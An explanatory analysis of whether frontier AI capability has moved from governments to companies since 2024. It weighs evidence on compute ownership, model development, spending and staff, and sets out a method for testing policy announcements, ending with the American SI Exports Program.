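# Has frontier AI capability moved from states to firms since 2024? How to weigh the evidence

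## What counts as a firm, a state and frontier AI capability

Frontier AI capability is the ability to build and run the most advanced AI models. It takes computing power, the models themselves, skilled staff and money. Governments once held a good deal of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists Summit, at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as the most powerful AI supercomputer in its dataset in 2019. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis.

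Several events since the end of 2024 have led commentators to say that frontier capability is passing from states to firms. The claim is hard to test as it stands because "passing" could mean a change of owner, user or legal power. Companies may also own the machines while governments use them, and a government may own part of a company.

### Computing power, models, staff and money

Computing power, or compute, comes from data centers that hold thousands of specialised chips. Developers use it to train models and to run them. In training, software processes an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Running the model, called inference, applies the finished weights to whatever a user types. One training run needs vastly more compute than one answer, but a popular model gives a great many answers.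 *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Amazon's cloud division has put inference at 90% of its workload. By contrast, the research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research, which includes training.

A state that obtained a model's weights would have little capability without chips to run the model. Running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips, which is enough to serve a small office, but serving the public takes thousands.

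Compute is the easiest of the four ingredients to count. Chips are physical objects with published specifications, and large data centers draw so much power that they are hard to hide. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, but anyone with a model's file can easily copy it. Staff have no standard unit. Ten researchers who have trained a frontier model are worth more than a hundred who have not, but nobody can say how much more. Money has standard units, but promised funding is different from actual spending.

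Analysts rely on compute for this reason, but training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges. The location of a data center also does not show what runs inside it. And a count of chips would miss a transfer of expertise, such as a company hiring away the whole staff of a government AI institute.

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the formula:

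H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit performance. The unit measures a chip's rated peak performance, which real workloads may not reach.

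A frontier developer is a company that trains the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Which companies qualify is a matter of judgment unless a law defines the term. California's Senate Bill 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or begun to. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. A fixed threshold becomes outdated, however. In early 2024 no publicly known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027. Epoch AI prefers a moving frontier, which includes both the developers with the most compute and those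 with less compute whose models compete with the best.

The big owners of chips are the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centers, and most frontier developers are not among them. The US hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All of them except Meta rent out part of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost everything they use. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company in its tally of owners and to the developer in its tally of users, so adding the two tallies would count those chips twice.

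A developer that rents chips may not control all the chips that run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own customers access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the developer may have no operational control over the chips used to serve those customers and be unable to move them to research.

### Possession, access and authority

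Possession means owning or operating the chips, data centers or models. Access means being able to use capability that someone else owns. Authority is the legal power to inspect, set conditions on, halt or direct what the owner does.

Suppose a ministry pays a company for the use of its model, and a statute allows the government to order the company to switch that model off for everyone. The company has possession, the ministry has access and the government has authority. (The ministry's right to cancel its own subscription is not authority, because the company would go on serving everybody else.) Now let things change, one at a time:

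| What happens next | Possession | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry buys twice as many licences | No change | State gains | No change |
| The legislature repeals the switch-off power | No change | No change | State loses |
| The company builds a second data center | Firm gains | No change | No change |
| The company refuses to renew the contract | No change | State loses | No change |

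If the repeal and the new licences came in the same week, different newspapers could accurately report that the state was retreating from AI and that it was moving in. A signpost is an observable event or measure that someone takes as evidence of which way the balance is moving. It is useful only once it is clear which of these columns it belongs in.

The columns affect one another. Whoever possesses a chip can shut other people out by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply, without needing a statute, while a government with a legal claim has to make someone obey. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 775 data center projects outside the United States, stresses this limit on legal claims. Both the country where a data center stands and the country where its operator has its headquarters can claim jurisdiction over it. Whether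 either claim amounts to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

The researchers estimate that US companies operate 18% of those projects, but 48% by investment value. So when a government pays for a data center on its own soil, the US government may still have legal authority over the operator. The estimate is rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, or 36% by value, and used money as a stand-in for compute. But hosting a machine is different from having sole authority over it, whatever the exact percentage.

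### Which side a mixed case belongs to

National statisticians have sorted companies from governments for decades, and their rules work well here. The current standard is the *System of National Accounts 2025*, which the UN Economic and Social Council adopted in June 2025. A draft of its chapter on institutions, the United Nations' *Chapter 5 (2025 SNA) / Chapter 4 (BPM7)*, defines government units as legal entities established by political processes, with legislative, judicial or executive authority over others in an area. Regional and local governments qualify as well as central ones, so both California and the federal government are states for this purpose. A firm is a company that sells on the market and is not controlled by any government.

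Control, in the draft, is the ability to determine a company's general policy, meaning its main financial and operating decisions. The statisticians look at eight indicators:

- a majority of the votes
- power over the board
- power over senior appointments
- power over key committees
- a "golden share" with special rights
- regulation of the company
- the position of dominant customer
- loan conditions stricter than a bank would normally set

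One indicator can be enough to establish that a state controls a firm, or several weak ones can add up. Laws that apply to a whole industry do not amount to control, but regulation so tight that it dictates how a company does business could. Ordinary AI regulation therefore counts as state authority and does not change who possesses the capability.

A company is still a firm if a government owns a 10% stake with no special rights. The draft treats a holding of between 10% and 50% of the votes as a source of influence, and more than half as control. National accounts also classify each company as wholly public or wholly private. It is sensible to do the same here, counting all of the company's chips and models with the firms and recording the stake separately as state money. If the government later gains control, the whole company would count with the state from that date. A golden share counts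 as control only once circumstances allow the government to use it to set the company's policy. A company that sells only to public agencies may be under state control regardless of who owns its shares, but having even a minority of private customers usually indicates that it is not.

When a sovereign wealth fund invests in a private data center, it invests a state's money, so the state share of the financing rises. The data center becomes a state data center only if the fund also gains control. The UN scheme has one category for all foreign-controlled companies, so it would group a company controlled by a foreign government's fund with the subsidiaries of ordinary foreign businesses. For a question about states and firms, the foreign government still counts as a state. The investment does not change the host government's authority over the site.

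In October 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia chips for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois (*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, 2025). Governments have always bought their computers from companies, so the involvement of vendors doesn't decide who has possession. The state has possession if the department owns the finished machine, but if a vendor keeps ownership and the laboratory receives computing time, the firm has possession and the state has only access. Solstice could be either, or a blend, because the trade magazine DBTA describes a new partnership model that includes "industry investments and use cases" (*NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*). Until the contract terms establish who owns the chips, it is safest to classify Solstice as planned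 state access, with possession undetermined.

Labels are a poor guide to whether a project belongs to a state or a firm. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Companies appear to own most of these projects, according to Epoch AI.

### Gains that leave the balance alone

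Much of the news about AI power compares countries. Pilz and colleagues put about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset in the United States and 15% in China, and they report the split between the public and private sectors separately. The two splits can change independently. If Chinese companies doubled their purchases next year, both China's share and the private sector's share would rise. The "China" entry in Epoch AI's ownership figures refers to companies based in China and doesn't measure ownership by the Chinese government.

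If chips move to a country whose government directs its companies more closely, state authority over the world's compute indirectly increases. Showing this requires evidence about that government's powers as well as about where the chips went. Export rules are hard to classify for a similar reason. They usually target a rival state, but they work by giving a government authority over what its own chipmaking firms may sell.

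Trade between companies is a simpler case. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, from its competitor xAI, a deal that Epoch AI discusses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The deal matters a lot to both companies, but no government gained or lost anything by it.

### The starting line

The comparison starts at the end of 2024. The four events that people cite most often all came in the following seven months:

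- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023.
- **21 January 2025:** OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX announced Stargate, a data center venture.
- **13 May 2025:** The US Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, its January 2025 rule on chip exports.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House published its AI Action Plan.

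The data suit this date too. Epoch AI has estimated developers' compute at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which covers the starting date and a year on either side. Its quarterly ownership figures for the hyperscalers run from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. The earlier figures matter because the private share of AI supercomputing was already rising in 2019. Further growth after 2024 is therefore weak evidence that any of the four events caused it, unless the pace changed.

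The choice of starting date also affects what counts as a loss of state authority. Executive Order 14110 was in force at the end of 2024, so its revocation counts as a loss from that date. If the comparison starts in the summer of 2023, before the order existed, the revocation only restores the earlier situation. The Commerce Department issued the Diffusion Rule after the end of 2024 and dropped it four months later, so both actions fall within the period. Anyone who counts the rescission as a retreat by the state also has to count the rule itself as an advance.

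## Measuring who holds computing power, models and money

### AI supercomputers from 2019 to March 2025

Pilz and colleagues compiled their own dataset because no public one covered AI supercomputers. The usual ranking, the Top500 list, relies on owners to submit benchmark results voluntarily, and a cloud company has little reason to interrupt paid work to run the benchmark. Chinese owners stopped submitting results in 2022. The benchmark also uses 64-bit arithmetic, while most AI work uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

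The researchers looked for machines by running automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in twelve-day windows. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. This produced about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand and supplemented from the Top500 and other lists. A machine qualified if its AI chips were on one campus and, when it started operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system. After the researchers removed planned machines, likely duplicates and doubtful cases, 470 remained for the comparison of owners.

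The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, and coverage varies widely by company. It includes about 43% of the H100 chips that Meta reported owning, under 4% of Google's TPUs and nothing from Apple. It is therefore unsuitable for ranking companies, and Pilz and colleagues don't attempt to. The split between public and private owners is more reliable, because the main known bias works against the finding. Governments publicise their machines and companies often keep quiet about theirs, so the real private share was probably higher than the measured one. The 1% cutoff has the opposite effect. In March 2025 it was about 2,000 H100-equivalents, which excluded smaller university clusters opening that month, but machines of that size add little to the total.

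In 2019 companies owned slightly less than 40% of the computing power in the dataset and public bodies about 60%. By March 2025 companies had about 80% and public bodies about 15%. The rest belonged to mixed projects, which had owners from both sectors or were private but got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. Public bodies here include universities, so governments alone held less than 15%.

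The performance of the best company systems also grew faster, by 2.7 times a year against 1.9 times for the best public ones, and the 90% confidence intervals (2.5–2.9 and 1.6–2.2) do not overlap. El Capitan, at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the largest known public system in March 2025, with 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million, while the hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. Companies were therefore outspending governments by more than they were outperforming them, although the Colossus cost estimate could be off by a factor of three and national laboratories tend to get large discounts on chips.

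The timing matters most for the claim about 2025. Pilz and colleagues list the world's leading AI supercomputer at successive dates:

| Date | Leading system | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 and June 2020 | Summit | US government |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese government |
| June 2022 and June 2023 | Frontier | US government |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | Meta |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI |

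The lead passed to a company between June 2023 and June 2024, at least half a year before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The data end on 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after the revocation and the Stargate announcement, which is too little time to fill a data center. The rescission of the Diffusion Rule and the AI Action Plan both came after the data end. None of these four events can have caused the rise from 40% to 80%.

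Public computing power kept growing even as its share of the total fell. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of public machines grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over the period, while the private total grew by a factor of 2.7. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018. North America had 41, nearly seven times as many as in 2018, and China had 85. These counts include public-private projects and ignore size, but they suggest that states kept building, so "passed from states to firms" is the wrong description of what happened to computing power.

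### Computing power since the end of 2024

Newer figures exist, but most of them answer a different question.

| Measure | Latest result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Compute owned by the five US hyperscalers (Epoch AI) | 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 | Five firms with all other owners, most of them probably also firms |
| Compute used by OpenAI (Epoch AI) | 10–15% at the end of 2025 | One firm with all other users |
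| Compute used by the five best-supplied developers (Epoch AI) | Probably under half at the end of 2025 | Five firms with all other users |
| Largest single data centers | All company sites in November 2026 | Large sites of any owner |

Only the ranking of data centers could show a state overtaking a firm, and it covers only the largest ones. The hyperscaler share gives an indirect limit on state ownership, since governments could have owned at most the 29% that the hyperscalers did not own at the end of 2025. The real state share must be well below that, because the 29% also includes the chips of xAI, the cloud company CoreWeave and many smaller firms, as well as those of Chinese companies, which Epoch AI puts at just over 5% of the world total.

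The ceiling fell from 37% in less than two years. The state share could have shrunk, but the fall would fit equally well if small cloud companies had lost ground to Google while governments held steady. Epoch AI's figures cannot show which happened. It starts from total chip sales and assigns chips to the big buyers using Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, but it has no full breakdown of the remainder. The trend has also not been entirely one way. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers. Some of those may have been governments, but Nvidia did not identify them in that statement.

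The tally also begins with chips bought in 2022, so it leaves out older government machines. This hardly matters because Summit, one such machine, amounts to about 3,500 H100-equivalents by Pilz and colleagues' figures, and the world total at the end of 2025 was around 20 million.

Epoch AI warns that its estimates for the frontier developers are rougher. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If the data centers use a likely mix of Nvidia chips, the 2025 capacity amounts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used 20–30% of the chips in operation. The frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta add perhaps 15%, based on a guess that each uses about half of its parent company's compute.

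OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so OpenAI's share is rising. But it could be gaining that share from other companies' systems, such as the one that picks ads for Instagram users, rather than from governments.

The largest sites are easier to observe. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, and sometimes infers a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. In the ranking of 6 November 2026, New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, is first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. xAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The exact order shouldn't carry much weight, because the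 top three differ by less than a factor of 1.4 and about one estimate in five is off by more than that.

This ranking omits most public machines because it concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 megawatts, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Frontier, the public supercomputer that led the world in 2023, needs about 40 megawatts. But a government site of 800 megawatts would be very hard to overlook, so it is fair to conclude that no government openly operates a site close in size to the leaders.

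The leading companies' computing power is growing about as fast as it was before the events of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI data center by computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. The closest earlier figure, from Pilz and colleagues, is 3.0-fold a year for the largest company systems between 2019 and 2025, counting each machine at its best precision. Differences in method could account for the gap, and the faster series also starts five months before the first event.

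### Projecting the private share

The split of 80% private to 15% public dates from March 2025. Given the growth rates of the two totals, anyone can work out what the old trend alone would have produced since then. Treat everything that is not private as public, so that the split is 80 to 20, and call the starting amounts *P* and *S*. Then after *n* years:

private share = *P* × 2.7<sup>*n*</sup> ÷ (*P* × 2.7<sup>*n*</sup> + *S* × 1.8<sup>*n*</sup>)

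After one year, the private total is 80 × 2.7 = 216 and the public total is 20 × 1.8 = 36, so the private share is 216 ÷ 252, or about 86%. After two years, the totals are about 583 and 65, and the private share is 90%. A quicker method is to track the ratio of private to public computing power, which is multiplied by 2.7 ÷ 1.8 = 1.5 each year and so goes from 4 to 6 to 9.

Both figures are extrapolations, and nobody has measured either one. One way to judge the method is to test it on years with known data. The data run from the start of 2019 to March 2025, which is nearer six years than five. Starting from a private share of 40% in 2019, six years of growth give about 88%, eight points above the observed 80%. Five years of growth give about 84%, which is closer to the observed share but fits the period less well.

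Mixed projects explain part of the error. They made up about 5% of the dataset in 2025, and without them the private share was 84%. The growth rates are also averages fitted to uneven data. To get from 40% to 80% in exactly six years, the ratio of private to public would have to grow by a factor of about 1.35 a year instead of 1.5. Projecting at that slower rate gives 84% for March 2026 and 88% for March 2027.

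These figures provide a baseline for judging new ones. Suppose a survey in March 2027 found that companies owned 89% of AI supercomputing power. A journalist could truthfully call that a record, but it would match what the trend before 2025 already implied. A figure of 95% or 75% would need explaining.

### Who builds the models

Companies also dominate model development. Of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI recorded for 2025, industry produced 87, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI. Academia produced one on its own and five with companies, and two fell into the category "other". OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

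Epoch AI's staff use their judgment to select "notable" models, which may have advanced the state of the art, be historically important or be widely cited. The list is not a census, and it includes models well short of the frontier. A list of the largest training runs tracks the frontier more closely. Pilz and colleagues reproduce the top 25 as of March 2025. Companies trained all 25, and many came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

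The label "industry" covers some companies that governments control, so the 91.6% overstates the firms' share. One entry, Metabrain, belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco, which counts with the states here because the Saudi state owns most of it. A separate list of China's largest training runs includes TeleChat2-115B, from the state-owned China Telecom. The overstatement is probably small, because state-controlled companies are rare on these lists and neither of these two is among the leading developers.

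A larger problem is that the AI Index mainly compares industry with academia. Pilz and colleagues cite research that puts the academic share of large-scale models at about 65% in 2012 and 10% in 2023, so most of what companies gained over those years came from universities. Governments never trained many large models, and Stanford HAI's ranking of the top 20 organizations for 2025 includes only companies, universities and one nonprofit. There is therefore little evidence that model development moved from states to firms, before or after 2024.

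### Money

The spending figures cover different periods and different kinds of spending, so it helps to see them together first.

| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2025 | $413 billion |
| The same four companies, projected | 2026 | $600–700 billion |
| US federal contracts that mention AI: money committed | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion |
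| The same contracts: maximum possible value | September 2023 to March 2026 | $91.8 billion |
| US federal contracts and grants for AI | 2013 to 2024 | $20.4 billion |

The company totals come from Quartz (2026), which took them from the investment site The Motley Fool. The 2025 figure was 84% higher than in 2024. The 2026 range dates from May 2026, and companies revise their plans every quarter.

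Epoch AI puts Google's 2025 capital expenditure at about $90 billion, while Stanford HAI puts it at more than $150 billion. The lower figure fits the $413 billion total better. After subtracting Epoch AI's figures for Microsoft (about $110 billion) and Meta ($72 billion), it leaves about $141 billion for Amazon, which Epoch AI describes as the biggest spender of the group. The higher figure would leave Amazon with about $81 billion, less than Microsoft. The $413 billion overstates these companies' AI spending because it includes Amazon's warehouses, and none of the companies reports how much of its total goes to AI. It also leaves out Oracle, which spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025.

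In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched the descriptions of federal contracts for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 contracts in the latest period. The government had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which allow for up to $91.8 billion if agencies place every possible order. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of that maximum.

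Spread over two and a half years, $7.2 billion is about $2.9 billion a year. The four companies' capital expenditure in 2025 was roughly 140 times that. Even if agencies spent the maximum value of $91.8 billion in a single year, it would be only 22% of what the companies spent in 2025.

The search misses contracts that buy AI without using the term, as well as grants, salaries and the running costs of government laboratories. It also includes contracts where AI is a minor feature. Some of the counts are inconsistent. Denford and colleagues report 657 Defense Department contracts in an earlier batch that contained 489 contracts in total. A more complete count would close the gap only if it included more than a hundred times as much money.

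Federal spending is at least growing quickly. The previous batch, covering January 2022 to September 2023, came to $675 million, or about $34 million a month. The latest is about $240 million a month, seven times as much. That is proportionally faster growth than in the companies' capital expenditure. Some of the rise may be due only to officials and vendors writing "AI" in descriptions where they once wrote "analytics". The contract money also goes to companies, which can use it to build more capability themselves.

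The American comparison also doesn't apply to every country. Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI. That is about nine times the $20.4 billion that the US government spent on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

### Staff

A search found no adequate data on staff. The useful figures would be how many people with experience training frontier models work for companies and how many for governments, both at the end of 2024 and now.

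The available figures don't show how AI staff are divided between governments and firms. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report, says that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the additional graduates went to universities rather than industry. That reverses an older pattern, but most universities are not part of government, and few new PhDs have managed a large training run. Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, but this figure compares countries and does not separate public employers from private ones.

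### Secret, rented and regulated machines

Pilz and colleagues used public information, so their dataset would miss a classified military or intelligence system. Chip sales limit how much this could matter. Nvidia's revenue includes chips sold for secret systems, so Epoch AI's ownership figures count them in the unexplained remainder. That remainder and everything else the hyperscalers don't own make up at most 29% of the total. Only chips from a maker outside the tally would be left out. Secret systems could make the state share noticeably larger than it appears from public records, but they could not put governments ahead of the hyperscalers.

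Rented capacity is the bigger gap. The ownership figures count rented chips as the cloud company's, and none of these datasets shows how many chips governments rent. Firms can also use state-owned chips. Pilz and colleagues think the French company Mistral probably trained Mistral Large, one of the 25 largest training runs, on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. Renting also has practical limits, since most academic researchers can't afford even a few thousand chips.

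Ownership figures also don't measure authority. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the government's authority over AI changed but the ownership of chips did not. But ownership does affect what a government knows. Pilz and colleagues warn that as companies take over the leading machines and publish less about them, governments lose track of how fast AI is advancing and even of how much computing power is on their own territory. They suggest requiring companies to report the size and performance of their largest systems.

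## Testing whether an announcement moved any resources

Counts of chips and spending show how the balance has shifted over a year or more, but they are published months late and seldom show which event caused a change. Anyone judging a single announcement can instead ask five questions: what resource it involves, how much of it has been carried out, what would have happened without it, who could reverse it, and how it changes who possesses the resource, who can use it and who has authority over it.

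### Name the resource, the giver and the receiver

The first step is to restate the announcement in one plain sentence that names a giver, a resource and a receiver, such as "The Energy Department pays a cloud company $50 million for computing time." The resource may be chips, money, data, staff or a legal power. A sentence like "Government and industry will work together to secure leadership in AI" doesn't qualify because it describes no transfer.

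Some events need two sentences. If a national laboratory lets a company train a model on its scientific data in return for free use of the model, the state gives the firm data, and the firm gives the state access to the model. For new construction, the giver is whoever pays. If the official text is too vague to support even one sentence, the event is a statement of intent and can't be tested until details come out.

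### Find the stage reached

A measure can be announced, legally in force, funded or delivered. Press releases are a poor guide to which stage it has reached, and they can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. In November 2026 the US Army invited companies to build power plants, with optional data centers, at nine of its sites. The announcement called the posting a request for information, a term the Army had used earlier in the year for market research. *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, points out that the document was a formal request for proposals, which leads to a binding term sheet and then a lease. But proposals aren't due until 18 January 2027, so the Army has not yet leased anything under it.

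For public money, the US budget has its own terms for the stages. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines them in *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005). In outline:

- **Authorization:** a law sets up or continues a program. It may name a sum but usually provides no money.
- **Appropriation:** a law allows an agency to commit money, and the Treasury to pay it out, for a stated purpose.
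- **Obligation:** the agency makes a commitment that legally binds the government to pay, for example by signing a contract.
- **Outlay:** the government pays.

Suppose Congress authorizes $1 billion for a public AI computing center and appropriates $400 million. An agency signs a contract for $250 million and pays $60 million in the first year. A headline could accurately give any of these four sums, but only the $60 million has left the Treasury. That payment doesn't prove that any working equipment was delivered, since governments sometimes pay for part of a machine before it works.

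The federal budget records a loan or loan guarantee at its estimated lifetime cost to the government, which is usually far below the amount lent. A guarantee that lets a borrower raise $1 billion may appear in the budget as a subsidy of a few million dollars.

Private investment moves from pledge to signed contract to spending to operating megawatts. Stargate's headline sum of $500 billion was a pledge. A signed contract is better evidence, although it may let either side leave if the site gets no power or a lender pulls out. Spending appears in the accounts of listed companies. An unlisted developer files no such accounts, but its listed suppliers often disclose the total value of the contracts their customers have signed. Operating megawatts are the best evidence of delivery, because a data center that draws a lot of power almost certainly has working machines in it. OpenAI's operating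 capacity grew by about 1.3 gigawatts during 2025.

Announcing a change to a rule, formally making it and enforcing the rule are also separate steps. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, but its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, did not formally rescind it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau adds that the rule "has never been enforced", though it had formally existed for about 22 months. Companies may still have planned around it, but that would need separate evidence.

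### Ask what would have happened anyway

If a company was already going to build a data center, a ceremony with the president adds nothing to the company's capacity. The effect of an announcement is the amount of resources delivered minus the amount that would have been delivered without it. Nobody can observe the second amount, so we have to estimate it.

The best evidence is usually a document from before the announcement, such as a permit application or a spending plan that already includes the project. If a company had plans for 600 megawatts and then announces 900, at most 300 are new. The earlier trend, such as the one projected above for the private share of computing power, is a weaker guide but nearly always available.

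Firms that a government turned down for help can serve as a comparison for the ones it picked. But officials tend to pick stronger applicants, who would probably have done better anyway, so a simple comparison makes the help look more effective than it was.

### Ask who could undo it, and how fast

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110. Replacing a regulation normally takes months, though an agency can stop enforcing it much sooner. Only Congress can repeal a federal statute, but a court can strike one down. Congress can also cancel an appropriation before the agency has obligated the money. After signing a contract, the agency can usually end it early, but it has to pay the contractor's costs up to that point.

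Physical assets are harder to reverse than a gain that the next president could cancel with a signature, so they deserve more weight. An owner can switch off a data center in minutes, but a government that wants its own may wait years, and chips that a customer abroad has already installed are hard to recall.

### Record possession, access and authority separately

Each event gets three entries, each labeled with the stage it has reached. When an agency pays to use a company's model, the payment should be recorded separately from the access it buys, because the money strengthens the firm. Netting the two straight away would hide the exchange.

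Different documents answer different parts of the test:

| What to find out | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Whether Congress has authorized or appropriated money | The text of the statute |
| Whether a rule or program is in force, and on what terms | The Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices |
| Whether an agency has obligated or paid money | USAspending, the public database of federal awards |
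| Whether a company has signed a contract or spent money | Its annual and quarterly filings, or its suppliers' |
| Whether a data center is running | Power records, permits and satellite images |
| What would have happened anyway | Budgets, filings and permits from before the event |
| Who could undo it | The termination clause of the contract, or the law behind the order |
| Who gains possession, access or authority | The ownership and usage terms of the contract, or the powers in the statute |

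### Four common errors

Removing a duty from a firm doesn't in itself add to the firm's capability, though people often treat it as if it did. When the Commerce Department said it would drop the Diffusion Rule, the announcement gave Nvidia no more chips. The state gave up some authority, but less than the rule's text suggested, because it had never enforced the rule. If a company later opened a data center abroad that the rule would have blocked, that would be a gain in possession, dated from the opening.

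Another error is to count one investment several times because several companies announce it. Suppose a developer agrees to pay $30 billion over five years to rent a data center. The cloud company that owns the site announces a $20 billion construction budget, and a chipmaker reports a $12 billion order for it. The announcements total $62 billion, but the data center costs $20 billion, because the construction budget includes the chips and the rent pays the cloud company back. Listing announcements by site and megawatts, rather than by company and dollars, exposes most of these overlaps.

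Contract ceilings cause similar confusion when people report them as commitments. For the federal AI contracts that Denford and colleagues counted, the ceiling was almost thirteen times the amount committed. A sum preceded by "up to" may be a ceiling.

A voluntary promise also differs from a legal power in what happens if the company refuses to comply. Under California's Senate Bill 53, the state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that walked away from it would face no legal penalty for doing so. A promise may still change a company's behaviour, but it doesn't change the entry in the authority column.

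### A worked example: the AI "national champions"

In November 2026 newspapers reported that the Trump administration was about to name more than two dozen US companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, mentions faster export licence approvals, government support abroad and access to federal financing. These benefits appear to be a large transfer from the state to firms.

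The benefits come from the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump established by Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. The Commerce Department runs it and now calls it the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. Consortia of companies assemble packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and US officials offer the approved packages to foreign governments and businesses. A "pre-set" consortium has a standing package and can apply without a buyer. A second route, for consortia that form around a particular deal, was due to open on 30 November 2026.

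**Has the designation happened?** *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department designated the first 33 consortia on 16 November. It is less clear whether this was the "national champions" announcement. The benefits match, and the Hindustan Times article attributes them to the program's website. But three days after the designations, Stan wrote that the champions were reportedly still to be named. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on 17 November, also describes the champions as a separate list that the government was still planning.

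The numbers don't settle the question. The 33 consortia have 19 different lead companies, because several lead more than one, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* explains. That is fewer than the two dozen or more champions that newspapers expected, but the consortia have other members too. (It is also a reminder not to count 33 consortia as 33 companies.)

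The department's call for proposals (Federal Register, 2026) uses the phrase differently. It defines a "National Champion Enterprise" as a foreign company that supplies the largest share of a package's hardware, or its AI models, for sale in its home country. Nvidia and OpenAI, as US companies, could not qualify. It is safest to record that the consortia were designated and that a separate title for US companies is unconfirmed.

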